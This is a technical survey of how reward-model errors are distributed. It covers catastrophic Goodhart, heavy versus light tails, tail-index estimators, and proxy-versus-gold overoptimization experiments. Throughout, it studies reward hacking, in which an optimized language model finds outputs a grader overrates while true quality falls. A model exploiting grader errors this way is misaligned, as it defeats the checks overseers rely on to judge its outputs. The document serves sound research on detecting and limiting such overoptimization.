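# Measuring the tail shape of reward-model errors on real outputs

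## Reward-model error, light and heavy tails, and how a tail index is estimated

A reward model is a machine-learning model, trained on human or AI preference judgements, that gives a numerical score to an output such as a chatbot's answer. Developers use reward models because training a language model requires judging very many outputs, and human judgement is slow and expensive. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models are one kind of grader, an automatic procedure that scores or passes an output. Other graders include language models acting as judges and suites of software tests.

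The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common problem in which a language model, optimized hard against the reward model's score, may find answers that the reward model rates highly but people do not prefer. When true quality falls while the score still rises, researchers call this overoptimization. Its severity depends partly on the reward model's largest errors, and on whether very large errors are extremely rare or just uncommon.

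Write $U$ for the proxy reward, the score that training optimizes, and $V$ for the true reward, the quality that the score stands in for. Nobody can observe $V$ directly, so experimenters substitute a gold reward, which may be a stronger reward model, a human label or a checked answer. The error is $X = U - V$, which gives

$$U = V + X.$$

A large positive $X$ means that the reward model has badly overrated an output. The decomposition is the one in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which brought the question of $X$'s tail to language models in particular. It assumes that $V$ is measured in the same units as $U$, a convention that causes some problems discussed below.

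In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, here to possible outputs. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the language model before optimization, and its outputs define the distribution on which "rare" has a meaning. There are two common ways to optimize from there. In best-of-n, one draws $n$ outputs from the base policy for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without any further training. RLHF changes the model itself, and usually maximizes

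$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy, in nats when natural logarithms are used. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows when the new policy often produces outputs that the base policy rarely produced. For instance, if the new policy produces only outputs from a set that the base policy hits once in a thousand tries, and keeps the same relative odds inside the set, the divergence is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ nats, a bound stated in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The bound is about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1000$.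 The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per nat, in the hope that a policy close to the base policy stays where the reward model's errors are small.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution is the function $P(X > x)$ for large $x$. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential, which formally means that

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{\lambda x} P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0,$$

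and otherwise it is light. Compare $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$ with $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$. Going from $x = 10$ to $x = 20$ divides the exponential chance by about 22,000 and the power-law chance by 8. Going on from 20 to 40 divides the exponential chance by almost 500 million and the power-law chance, again, by 8.

The tail index $\xi$ is a second way to describe the tail's shape, using a single number. It is above 0 for power laws (a tail $x^{-\alpha}$ has $\xi = 1/\alpha$), 0 for tails of exponential type, and below 0 for tails that stop at an upper limit. Some papers report $\alpha$ and others $\xi$, and both are called the tail index, so values from different papers can be compared only after checking which one each paper uses.

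The two descriptions do not quite line up:

| Distribution | $P(X > x)$ for large $x$ | Heavy? | $\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | $1 - x$, ending at 1 | no | −1 |
| Normal | roughly $e^{-x^2/2}$ | no | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-x}$ | no | 0 |
| Lognormal | roughly $e^{-(\ln x)^2/2}$ | yes | 0 |
| Normal raised to the eighth power | roughly $e^{-x^{1/4}/2}$ | yes | 0 |
| Power law | $x^{-3}$ | yes | 1/3 |

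A positive $\xi$ implies a heavy tail, but some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have $\xi = 0$. Zhang and colleagues use a different parameter, $\theta$, to describe some tails with $\xi = 0$, those no heavier than roughly $e^{-x^\theta}$. A $\theta$ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails, 1 to exponential tails, and anything below 1 to heavy tails.

No deployed reward model can strictly have heavy-tailed errors under either definition. A model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many inputs, so one of them has the highest score and the tail ends there. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution "effectively" heavy-tailed if it takes sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution models it well over the range it covers. This is reasonable, though it turns a yes-or-no property into a judgement about range. The shape of the tail matters only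 up to the scores that optimization can reach. A grader that returns a probability between 0 and 1 has hardly any room to be effectively heavy-tailed on that scale, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward among the ways to prevent the failure they describe.

### What the shape changes

The central result of Kwa and colleagues is that the tail of the proxy reward distribution determines whether a small KL divergence can greatly raise the mean. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is another distribution whose mean exceeds $M$ and whose KL divergence from the original is below $\epsilon$. If the distribution is light-tailed, a bounded KL divergence keeps the mean bounded, and the gain in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The paper also extends the heavy-tailed result to language models, where adding a given token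 to a text always produces the same new text and the score depends only on the finished text. If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the base policy.

Now suppose that $V$ is light-tailed and that the errors make $U$ heavy-tailed. A policy with almost no KL divergence from the base policy must then have almost the same average $V$ as the base policy, but its proxy reward can still be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

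A small calculation shows where the cheapness comes from. Let the errors of the base policy follow $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, and leave $V$ aside, so that whatever raises $X$ raises $U$ by the same amount. The base policy produces an error above 1000 once in a billion outputs. Build a new policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand, and keep the relative odds among them, and among all other outputs, as they were. For power laws the average above a threshold is proportional to the threshold: Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, give it as $\alpha u/(\alpha - 1)$, which is 1500 for $\alpha = 3$ and $u = 1000$. One output in a thousand with an average of 1500 raises the overall mean by about 1.5. The cost is

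$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \times \ln\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.0138 - 0.0010 \approx 0.013 \text{ nats}.$$

With an exponential tail, $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$, errors above 1000 average 1001, so the same change raises the mean by about 1.0. The base policy's chance of an error above 1000 is $e^{-1000}$, and raising it to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of about 0.99 nats. That is about 77 times as much as in the previous example, for a smaller gain.

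In the exponential case, reweighting every output by an exponential function of its error raises the mean by 1.0 with the fewest nats. It takes 0.31 nats, less than moving probability so far out. For small gains, then, the two tails differ only in degree, but for large gains they differ in kind. A gain of 150 requires at least 145 nats with the exponential tail. With the power law, moving one ten-thousandth of the probability beyond an error of one million achieves the same gain with about 0.003 nats, less than the gain of 1.5 required. The resulting policy behaves like the base policy 9,999 times in 10,000, so someone who read a few hundred of its outputs would probably notice no difference.

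For light-tailed errors the news is better, on a condition. If $X$ and $V$ are both light-tailed, $V$ has no upper bound, and $X$ is independent of $V$, then the optimal policy's average true reward grows without limit as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ goes to zero. The same split shows up in another model of optimization, in which one simply keeps outputs with $U$ above a threshold and raises the threshold. Under independence, and with slightly stronger conditions on the tails, a heavy-tailed error brings the average $V$ of the survivors back to the base policy's average, while a light-tailed error lets it rise without limit. (The version of "light" that this last proof needs is strict enough to exclude the plain exponential.)

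El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a related conclusion in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure as someone optimizes the measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines which one holds.

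The heavy-tail theorem shows that policies with high proxy reward, low KL divergence and little gain in $V$ exist, but not that a real training run would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that with a fixed KL penalty the proxy reward and the KL divergence both keep growing, so $V$ could grow too. They worry more about set-ups that cap the KL divergence or steer it to a target value.

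Best-of-n has to draw a rare output before it can select it, so it cannot single out such outputs at low KL divergence. With the power law above, best-of-1000 has an expected maximum error of about 13.5, against about 7.5 for the exponential tail, with a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats in both cases. This is far from the theorem's result, where reward can grow arbitrarily large with almost no KL divergence. For tails with a given $\theta$ (a family that includes the lighter of the heavy tails but no power laws), Zhang and colleagues prove that the best-of-n reward grows no faster than about $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$. They conclude that best-of-n does not show severe catastrophic Goodhart in that family.

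The independence condition is the most doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues say that practice seems to violate it. They give an example where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true quality, yet optimization still fails. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, because the error has a wider spread than $V$. As the threshold rises, the average $V$ among outputs scoring above it stays bounded. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the calculation gives 1, because among the outputs with errors, those with $V$ close to 1 need the smallest error to pass the threshold. The average is bounded either way. They suspect that this kind of dependence causes the overoptimization found in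 experiments with gold reward models.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) also drop the independence assumption and report that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when goal and discrepancy are both light-tailed. The counterexample is valid, so their result must use a criterion or conditions that exclude it. They do show a case where dependence leads to overoptimization when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. A finding of light tails therefore rules out one cause of failure but not the others.

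### Which tail a study measures

A statement such as "this reward model is light-tailed" can refer to quite different quantities, depending on four choices. A result for one combination of these choices does not automatically hold for another.

A study may measure the tail of the proxy reward $U$ or of the error $X$. Measuring $U$ only requires sampling outputs and scoring them. Measuring $X$ also requires a gold reward for every output, and the measured error then includes the gold reward's errors. Kwa and colleagues measured only $U$, on two open reward models, and treated light tails in $U$ as a strong indication that the error is light-tailed. They note that $U$ can be light-tailed when $X$ and the true reward $V$ are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual.

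A light upper tail for $U$ guarantees a light upper tail for $X$ only if very bad outputs are also exponentially rare. For example, $X = U - V$ can exceed 10 only if $U$ exceeds 5 or $V$ is below −5. A very bad output with a middling score has a large error but does not appear in the upper tail of $U$. Conversely, a heavy-tailed $U$ need not mean heavy-tailed error, because the true reward may be heavy-tailed itself. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that earns its actual profit as reward.

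Tail shape can be measured on outputs pooled over many prompts or on outputs for a single prompt. The single-prompt distribution is arguably the relevant one, because best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt and the KL penalty is a sum of terms for individual prompts. Pooling can produce a heavy tail from light ones. For example, the errors for each prompt might be exponential, with tail $e^{-rx}$, where the rate $r$ varies across prompts according to a gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 1. Every prompt then has $\xi = 0$, but the pooled tail is $(1 + x)^{-3}$, a power law with $\xi = 1/3$. Pooling can also hide a heavy tail. If one prompt in ten thousand has heavy-tailed errors, the pooled distribution is heavy-tailed in principle, but a sample of a few thousand prompts will most likely contain no such prompt.

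Preference training also complicates pooling scores across prompts, because comparing two answers to the same prompt constrains only the difference between their scores. The usual training objective would not change if the reward model added 3 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtracted 2 from the score of every answer to another. Pooled scores therefore mix real differences between prompts with arbitrary offsets.

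The choice of model that generates the scored outputs also matters, because the theorems concern the base policy. A model already trained against the score produces a different distribution of outputs. In the simplest case, the tail keeps its shape. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective multiplies the base probability of an output by $e^{U/\beta}$, so if the base scores have the tail $e^{-x}$ and $\beta = 2$, the optimized scores have the tail $e^{-x/2}$, which is still exponential but decays half as fast. A real training run stops short of the exact solution and may produce a narrow range of outputs with nearly equal scores, whose distribution would then reflect the trained policy rather than the base policy. Sampling random strings of tokens amounts to choosing another base policy.

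Finally, the study may use the raw score or a rescaled one, and this is where mistakes are easiest to make. Zhang and colleagues made heavy-tailed rewards for a stress test by replacing each score $r$ with $\mathrm{sign}(r)\,|r|^\kappa$ for powers $\kappa$ up to 10. If the original scores have normal-like tails, the transformed ones have $\theta = 2/\kappa$, so the eighth power gives $\theta = 1/4$, which is heavy. It turns scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 256, 6,561 and 65,536 without changing how the outputs rank.

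Whether the change matters depends on the optimizer. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so it picks the same outputs before and after. A KL-penalized training run depends on the size of the reward, which is now heavy-tailed. The change also shows how much the theorems depend on independence. Start with independent normal $X$ and $V$, where selecting on $U$ makes $V$ rise, and then raise the scores to the eighth power. The error, meaning the new score minus $V$, is now heavy-tailed, but selecting by score still makes $V$ rise because it picks the same outputs. This does not contradict the theorems, because the new error depends strongly on $V$. It does show that a heavy-tailed error is not enough by itself to make selection fail.

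Real graders have such transformations built in. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted tails to the output of a toxicity classifier and got indices of about 0.9 to 1.2 from the classifier's probabilities, but near 0 from the same probabilities on the logit scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The positive indices for the raw probabilities could not have been right, because a probability cannot exceed 1. *Best-of-Tails* (2026), a study of how to choose among sampled answers, deliberately transforms scores $r$ that cannot exceed 1 and estimates the index of $1/(1 - r)$. On that scale, a score with a uniform distribution just below the ceiling has an index of 1, and a large index means that scores thin out slowly as they approach the ceiling. This index is therefore not comparable to an index for raw scores.

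Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping or compressing a heavy-tailed reward, as researchers do with Atari game scores, can sometimes make it light-tailed. But if the true reward does take large values, clipping introduces its own error. The trading agent, for example, would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

### Estimating the shape from a sample

The least formal method is a quantile plot, which shows each sorted observation against the value expected at its rank under a reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. Adding a constant to all scores moves the line, and multiplying them by a constant changes its slope, but neither bends it. The exponential distribution is the natural reference here. A heavy tail bends the right-hand end upwards with ever-increasing slope, and a tail lighter than exponential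 bends it downwards. A plot against the normal distribution is less informative, because an upward bend shows only that the tail is heavier than normal, which is also true of an exponential tail.

Any such plot has very few points at the far end, where the tail's shape should be clearest. The largest of 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1 has an expected value of about 10.9 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a single stray point at that end is weak evidence about the tail's shape.

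The Hill estimator puts a number on the shape for positive $\xi$. Let $X_{(1)} \ge X_{(2)} \ge \dots$ be the observations in descending order, and choose how many of the largest, $k$, to count as the tail. The estimate is

$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}.$$

For an exact power law, the logarithm of the ratio of an observation to the threshold has an exponential distribution with mean $\xi$, so the average of these logarithms estimates $\xi$. The standard error in this ideal case is $\xi/\sqrt{k}$. *Flexible Extreme Value Inference And Hill Plots* (2015) gives the corresponding variance. With $\xi = 1/3$ and $k = 300$, the standard error is about 0.019.

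Real tails follow a power law only far out, if at all. A small $k$ leaves few observations and makes the estimate noisy. A large $k$ brings in data from the body of the distribution, where the formula does not apply, and the resulting bias can be significant, according to *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014). The standard remedy is to draw a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every $k$, and take the height of its plateau as the index. If the plot has no plateau, the sample offers no good evidence of a power law.

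The Hill formula can make light-tailed reward-model errors look heavy-tailed. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so the estimate is positive for any data with a positive threshold, whether or not the tail is heavy. For example, with 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution, where $\xi$ is 0, using the top 1% gives $k = 300$ and a threshold of about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The expected Hill estimate is then about 0.18, and the usual standard error is about $0.18/\sqrt{300} \approx 0.011$, which puts the estimate 17 standard errors above zero. This is not evidence of a heavy tail, because the usual standard error is the estimate divided by $\sqrt{k}$, so the ratio of the two is $\sqrt{k}$ on every data set.

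More data helps little. For exponential draws, the estimate falls roughly as one over the threshold, and if the number of tail observations is fixed, the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws. Lowering the estimate to 0.05 with the same 300 tail observations would take over 50 billion draws.

Adding 5 to every score leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged, and the new scores describe the reward model's preferences equally well, but the Hill estimate drops to about 0.095. Subtracting 3 instead raises it to about 0.43. *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator* (Rácz, Kertész and Eisler, 2009) explains that multiplying all observations by a constant doesn't change the estimate, because the constant cancels in the ratios, but adding a constant does. A shift makes no difference to the index in the limit of infinite data, but in a finite sample it shortens the range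 over which the data look like a power law and biases the estimate. This may be tolerable in hydrology or insurance, where a flood or claim of zero is meaningful, but a reward score has no meaningful zero. Developers also often subtract the average score before training, as Zhang and colleagues do when they recalibrate their proxy reward by its mean and scale, and that alone can change a Hill estimate substantially.

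The shift can even make a heavy tail and a light one look alike. Adding 5 to every draw from the power law $x^{-3}$, which has $\xi = 1/3$, gives a Hill estimate of about 0.19 from the top 1%, almost the same as for the unshifted exponential. From the top 0.1%, the estimates are about 0.24 for the shifted power law and 0.13 for the exponential, but in a sample of 30,000 each estimate then uses only 30 observations, and the gap is little more than two standard errors. Shifts don't affect some versions of the Hill estimator; *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) builds on one that Fraga Alves introduced in 2001. Rácz and colleagues remark that her estimator converges slowly. Their own alternative estimates the shift along with the index, but has a wider spread than the ordinary procedure when there is no shift.

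Peaks over threshold, the other standard method, avoids the problem by working with differences instead of ratios. Choose a high threshold $u$, take the amounts $y = x - u$ by which observations exceed it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution,

$$P(Y \le y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

with a scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $1 - e^{-y/\sigma}$, the exponential, and for negative $\xi$ the distribution ends at $y = -\sigma/\xi$. The justification is a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which Charpentier and Flachaire count among the most important in the theory of extremes: for a very broad class of distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach this form as the threshold rises. Adding 5 to every score raises the threshold by 5 as well and leaves the excesses alone, and multiplying the scores changes only $\sigma$.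 Unlike the Hill estimator, the method can also return zero or a negative index.

The maximum-likelihood fit is less precise than the Hill estimator. Zhou gives its standard error as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ exceedances, valid for $\xi$ above −1/2. For the 300 largest exponential draws, the fitted index would be around 0 with a standard error of 0.06. For the power law, it would be 0.33 with a standard error of 0.08, with or without the added 5. That standard error is four times the Hill estimator's, but still small enough to tell the two distributions apart. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between models would take about 1,570 exceedances per model.

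Both methods depend on the choice of threshold. Charpentier and Flachaire note that in practice distributions follow a strict power law only very far out, "say above the 99.9% quantile", and the theorem describes a limit that a sample may not come near. A normal score raised to the eighth power shows the problem. Raising positive scores to a power multiplies their Hill estimate by that power, so the top 1% of these scores gives 8 times the 0.13 for plain normal scores, or about 1.04, even though the limiting index is 0. A generalized Pareto fit at the same threshold would also give an index far above 0. Even with the threshold at eight standard deviations of the original score, which fewer than one normal draw in $10^{15}$ exceeds, the Hill estimate would still be about 0.12. For an optimizer that never reaches that level, the tail is in practice a power law.

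## Comparing a proxy reward model with a gold reward model

Human labels are the obvious choice of gold reward, but measuring how quality changes as optimization gets stronger takes a very large number of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model as the gold reward. This gold model compares pairs of answers, smaller proxy models are trained on those comparisons, and the gold model then scores the answers that the proxies select.

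### The original experiment

The experiments used the same setting as InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI trained with RLHF to follow instructions. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The base policy, usually a 1.2-billion-parameter model, generated answers to a broad range of prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of these answers, and the team held back 10,000 pairs for testing. The answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as better, so the labels had none of the noise that human labellers would add.

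The team then optimized against each proxy, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the average proxy and gold scores during optimization. The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

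Most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, adding one raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so the penalty acted much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

Comparing the two scores requires common units. After the experiments, the team shifted each model's scores so that the base policy's average score was 0, scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, and rescaled each proxy's scores so that the differences between them best predicted the gold model's preferences.

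### The KL formula and the fitted curves

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone. Replace each output's proxy score by its percentile $u$ among the base policy's outputs, so that the base policy has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws then has the density $nu^{n-1}$. Under that density $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln(nu^{n-1})\,du = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

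This formula is exact if no two outputs tie and no single output has an appreciable probability. Otherwise it overestimates the divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence for policies that choose uniformly among 10 to 10,000 outputs. With ten equally likely outputs, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats at $n = 1000$.

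With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the average gold score relative to the base policy fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to $n = 1000$, about 6 nats, and then tested it with $n$ up to 60,000, about 10 nats. That makes it a real prediction over the added range, though the formula itself came from trying out shapes and not from a theory.

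In the best-of-n curve, $\alpha$ is the initial slope and $\beta$ sets how quickly the slope declines. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (One figure caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks 1 standard deviation above the base policy at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about $n = 150$. The curve returns to the base average at twice that distance, $d = 4$, which is 16 nats or an $n$ of about 24 million.

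The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite, so Gao and colleagues do not trust the curve there. One value of $\alpha$ fitted all proxy sizes, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with size. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, approximately logarithmically with the parameter count. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues advise against comparing methods by their KL divergence.

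A later paper, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), helps to interpret $\alpha$. It proves, in a simplified model, that if gold rewards are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within $K$ nats of the base policy can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If rewards are scaled so that $\sigma = 1$, this bound is a straight line in $d$ with a slope of about 1.4. Independent normal errors in the proxy would multiply the slope by the correlation between proxy and gold, but the line would stay straight. The coefficient $\beta$ therefore measures the departure from a straight line, which such errors cannot explain.

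### What the curves reveal about the tail

A small example shows how the predictions depend on the error distribution. Suppose that half of the base policy's answers are correct, with $V = 1$, and half are wrong, with $V = 0$. An answer with score $s$ is either correct with error $s - 1$ or wrong with error $s$. If the error is independent of $V$ and has density $p$, the odds that the answer is correct are $p(s-1)/p(s)$.

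For a standard normal error, the odds are $e^{s - 1/2}$, so a very high score is almost proof that the answer is correct. For a Laplace error (a two-sided exponential with scale 1), the odds are $e$ at every score above 1, so a higher score adds no information. For a power law, the odds tend to 1 as the score grows, because an error of $s - 1$ becomes hardly more likely than an error of $s$. The table gives the chance that an answer is correct. In the last column, the error is no longer independent of correctness. It is always normal, but its standard deviation is 2 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones.

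| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (power law) | Normal, wider for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

Raising $n$ in best-of-n is equivalent to moving down the table. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for a true reward with an upper limit. With independent normal errors, the average true reward of the selected output approaches that limit as $n$ grows. With Laplace errors it levels off below the limit, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the base average. If the errors are normal but their spread depends on $V$, the average approaches the value of $V$ where the spread is greatest, which may well be worse than the base average.

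A gold curve that rises and then falls could therefore come from either heavy-tailed independent errors or light-tailed dependent ones. A fall below the base average would count against the independent explanation, because a high score is more likely to come from a better output as long as the density of an independent error falls steadily in the tail. The best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues falls below the base average only after four times the KL divergence of the peak, which is an extrapolation when that point lies beyond the tested range.

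A curve that only rises doesn't prove that the tail is light either. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found that the true reward clearly turned down when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, even though that distribution also has a power-law tail and the average true reward must eventually return to where it started.

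A best-of-n gold curve alone cannot determine the tail of $X$, however long or precise the curve is. Raising scores to the eighth power, as in the earlier example, can make a light-tailed error heavy-tailed without changing which outputs best-of-n selects.

The proxy curve adds some information because it depends on the scale of the scores. Between $n = 1000$ and $n = 60{,}000$, the expected best score, measured from the base average, grows by a factor of about 1.3 if scores are normal, 1.6 if they are exponential and 4.3 if they have the tail $x^{-3}$. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ would also give 1.3. Gao and colleagues report that their proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and that the best-of-n curve bent slightly downwards, so the proxy scores behaved like normal ones over this range.

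That is evidence against independent heavy-tailed errors, which would have made $U$ heavy-tailed too. Independent normal errors don't fit either, because the gold score fell. Kwa and colleagues prefer the remaining explanation, that $X$ and $V$ are dependent. In a footnote, they also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open models they tested did not. The shape of the proxy curve makes this less likely, at least if the errors are independent, but the curve is an average over prompts, so a few unusual ones might not show up in it.

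Gao and colleagues had already shown that if the proxy's errors were independent and normal, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. They attribute most of the decline in gold score to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps. Its errors then depend on the kind of answer, and so probably on quality.

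"Dependence" here refers to errors measured on the scale of the trained scores. Suppose a network computed a score with independent heavy-tailed error, then transformed it to have a normal distribution without changing the order. Best-of-n would select the same outputs as with the original score, and the gold score would return to the base average, but the proxy curve would match that of normal scores. We could not distinguish this case from other kinds of dependence using only the two average curves.

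### Later experiments with gold models

Later researchers have used the same design mainly to find out when to stop optimizing against the proxy. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study methods that select among sampled outputs without further training. They define the hacking threshold as the setting beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence continue to increase. For best-of-n, the setting is $n$. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores.

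HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward, as a function of the setting, is either monotone or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is stated for every bounded, non-negative true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if outputs at proxy percentile $u$ have an average true reward of $u - u^{10} + u^{100}$, the average true reward under best-of-n rises to 0.55 at $n = 4$, falls to 0.45 near $n = 26$ and then rises towards 1. Gui and colleagues prove that the true reward under best-of-n has at most one peak if the average true reward has at most one peak as a function of the proxy percentile. Without that condition, the first peak may not be the best place to stop.

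The experiments used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. The proxies were small models from Pythia, an open family of language models, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons with either no label noise or 25% noise. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell, and stopping at the threshold kept the peak reward. In others, optimizing the proxy lowered the gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize.

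The threshold gives little information about the tail. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles before the analysis, which removes the tail of $U$. In a separate synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only among its highest-scoring outputs, by making the true reward fall as the proxy score rose there. Overoptimization followed, and its threshold depended on the size of the faulty region. Such errors do not require a heavy tail.

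Aouad and colleagues studied how the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons increased from 600 to 300,000, the peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, but a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and their test could not distinguish the two. In their theoretical model, normally distributed gold rewards and a shortage of comparisons are enough to limit optimization, without any heavy-tailed error.

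Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Best-of-Tails*, which a later section covers, compares proxy and gold rewards when the selection rule adapts to each prompt.

### What the individual differences would add

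All these curves are averages, and errors with very different tails can have the same average. An average gap of 1 between proxy and gold could mean that every selected output is overrated by 1, or that one in a hundred is overrated by 100 and the rest are scored correctly.

Gao and colleagues print individual scores for answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best-of-10 answer, a sponge, had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer, about a tornado, scored 0.90 and −0.34, and the best-of-30,000 answer, about a pothole, scored 0.95 and 0.55. On the printed scores, the proxy score minus the gold score is −0.25, 1.23 and 0.40, so the answer with the highest proxy score did not have the largest error.

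With such pairs for many outputs per prompt, a researcher could apply the methods of the previous section to $X$ itself, using a quantile plot or a peaks-over-threshold fit to describe its tail separately for each prompt. The researcher could also check whether errors spread more widely among bad outputs, the kind of dependence in the last column of the table above, and find large errors on outputs with middling scores, which best-of-n never selects.

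Large differences between proxy and gold scores may come from low gold scores, because gold scores can have a long lower tail. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of 8,192 answers to each of four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards low values. A study of differences should therefore report whether its largest errors come from high proxy scores or low gold ones.

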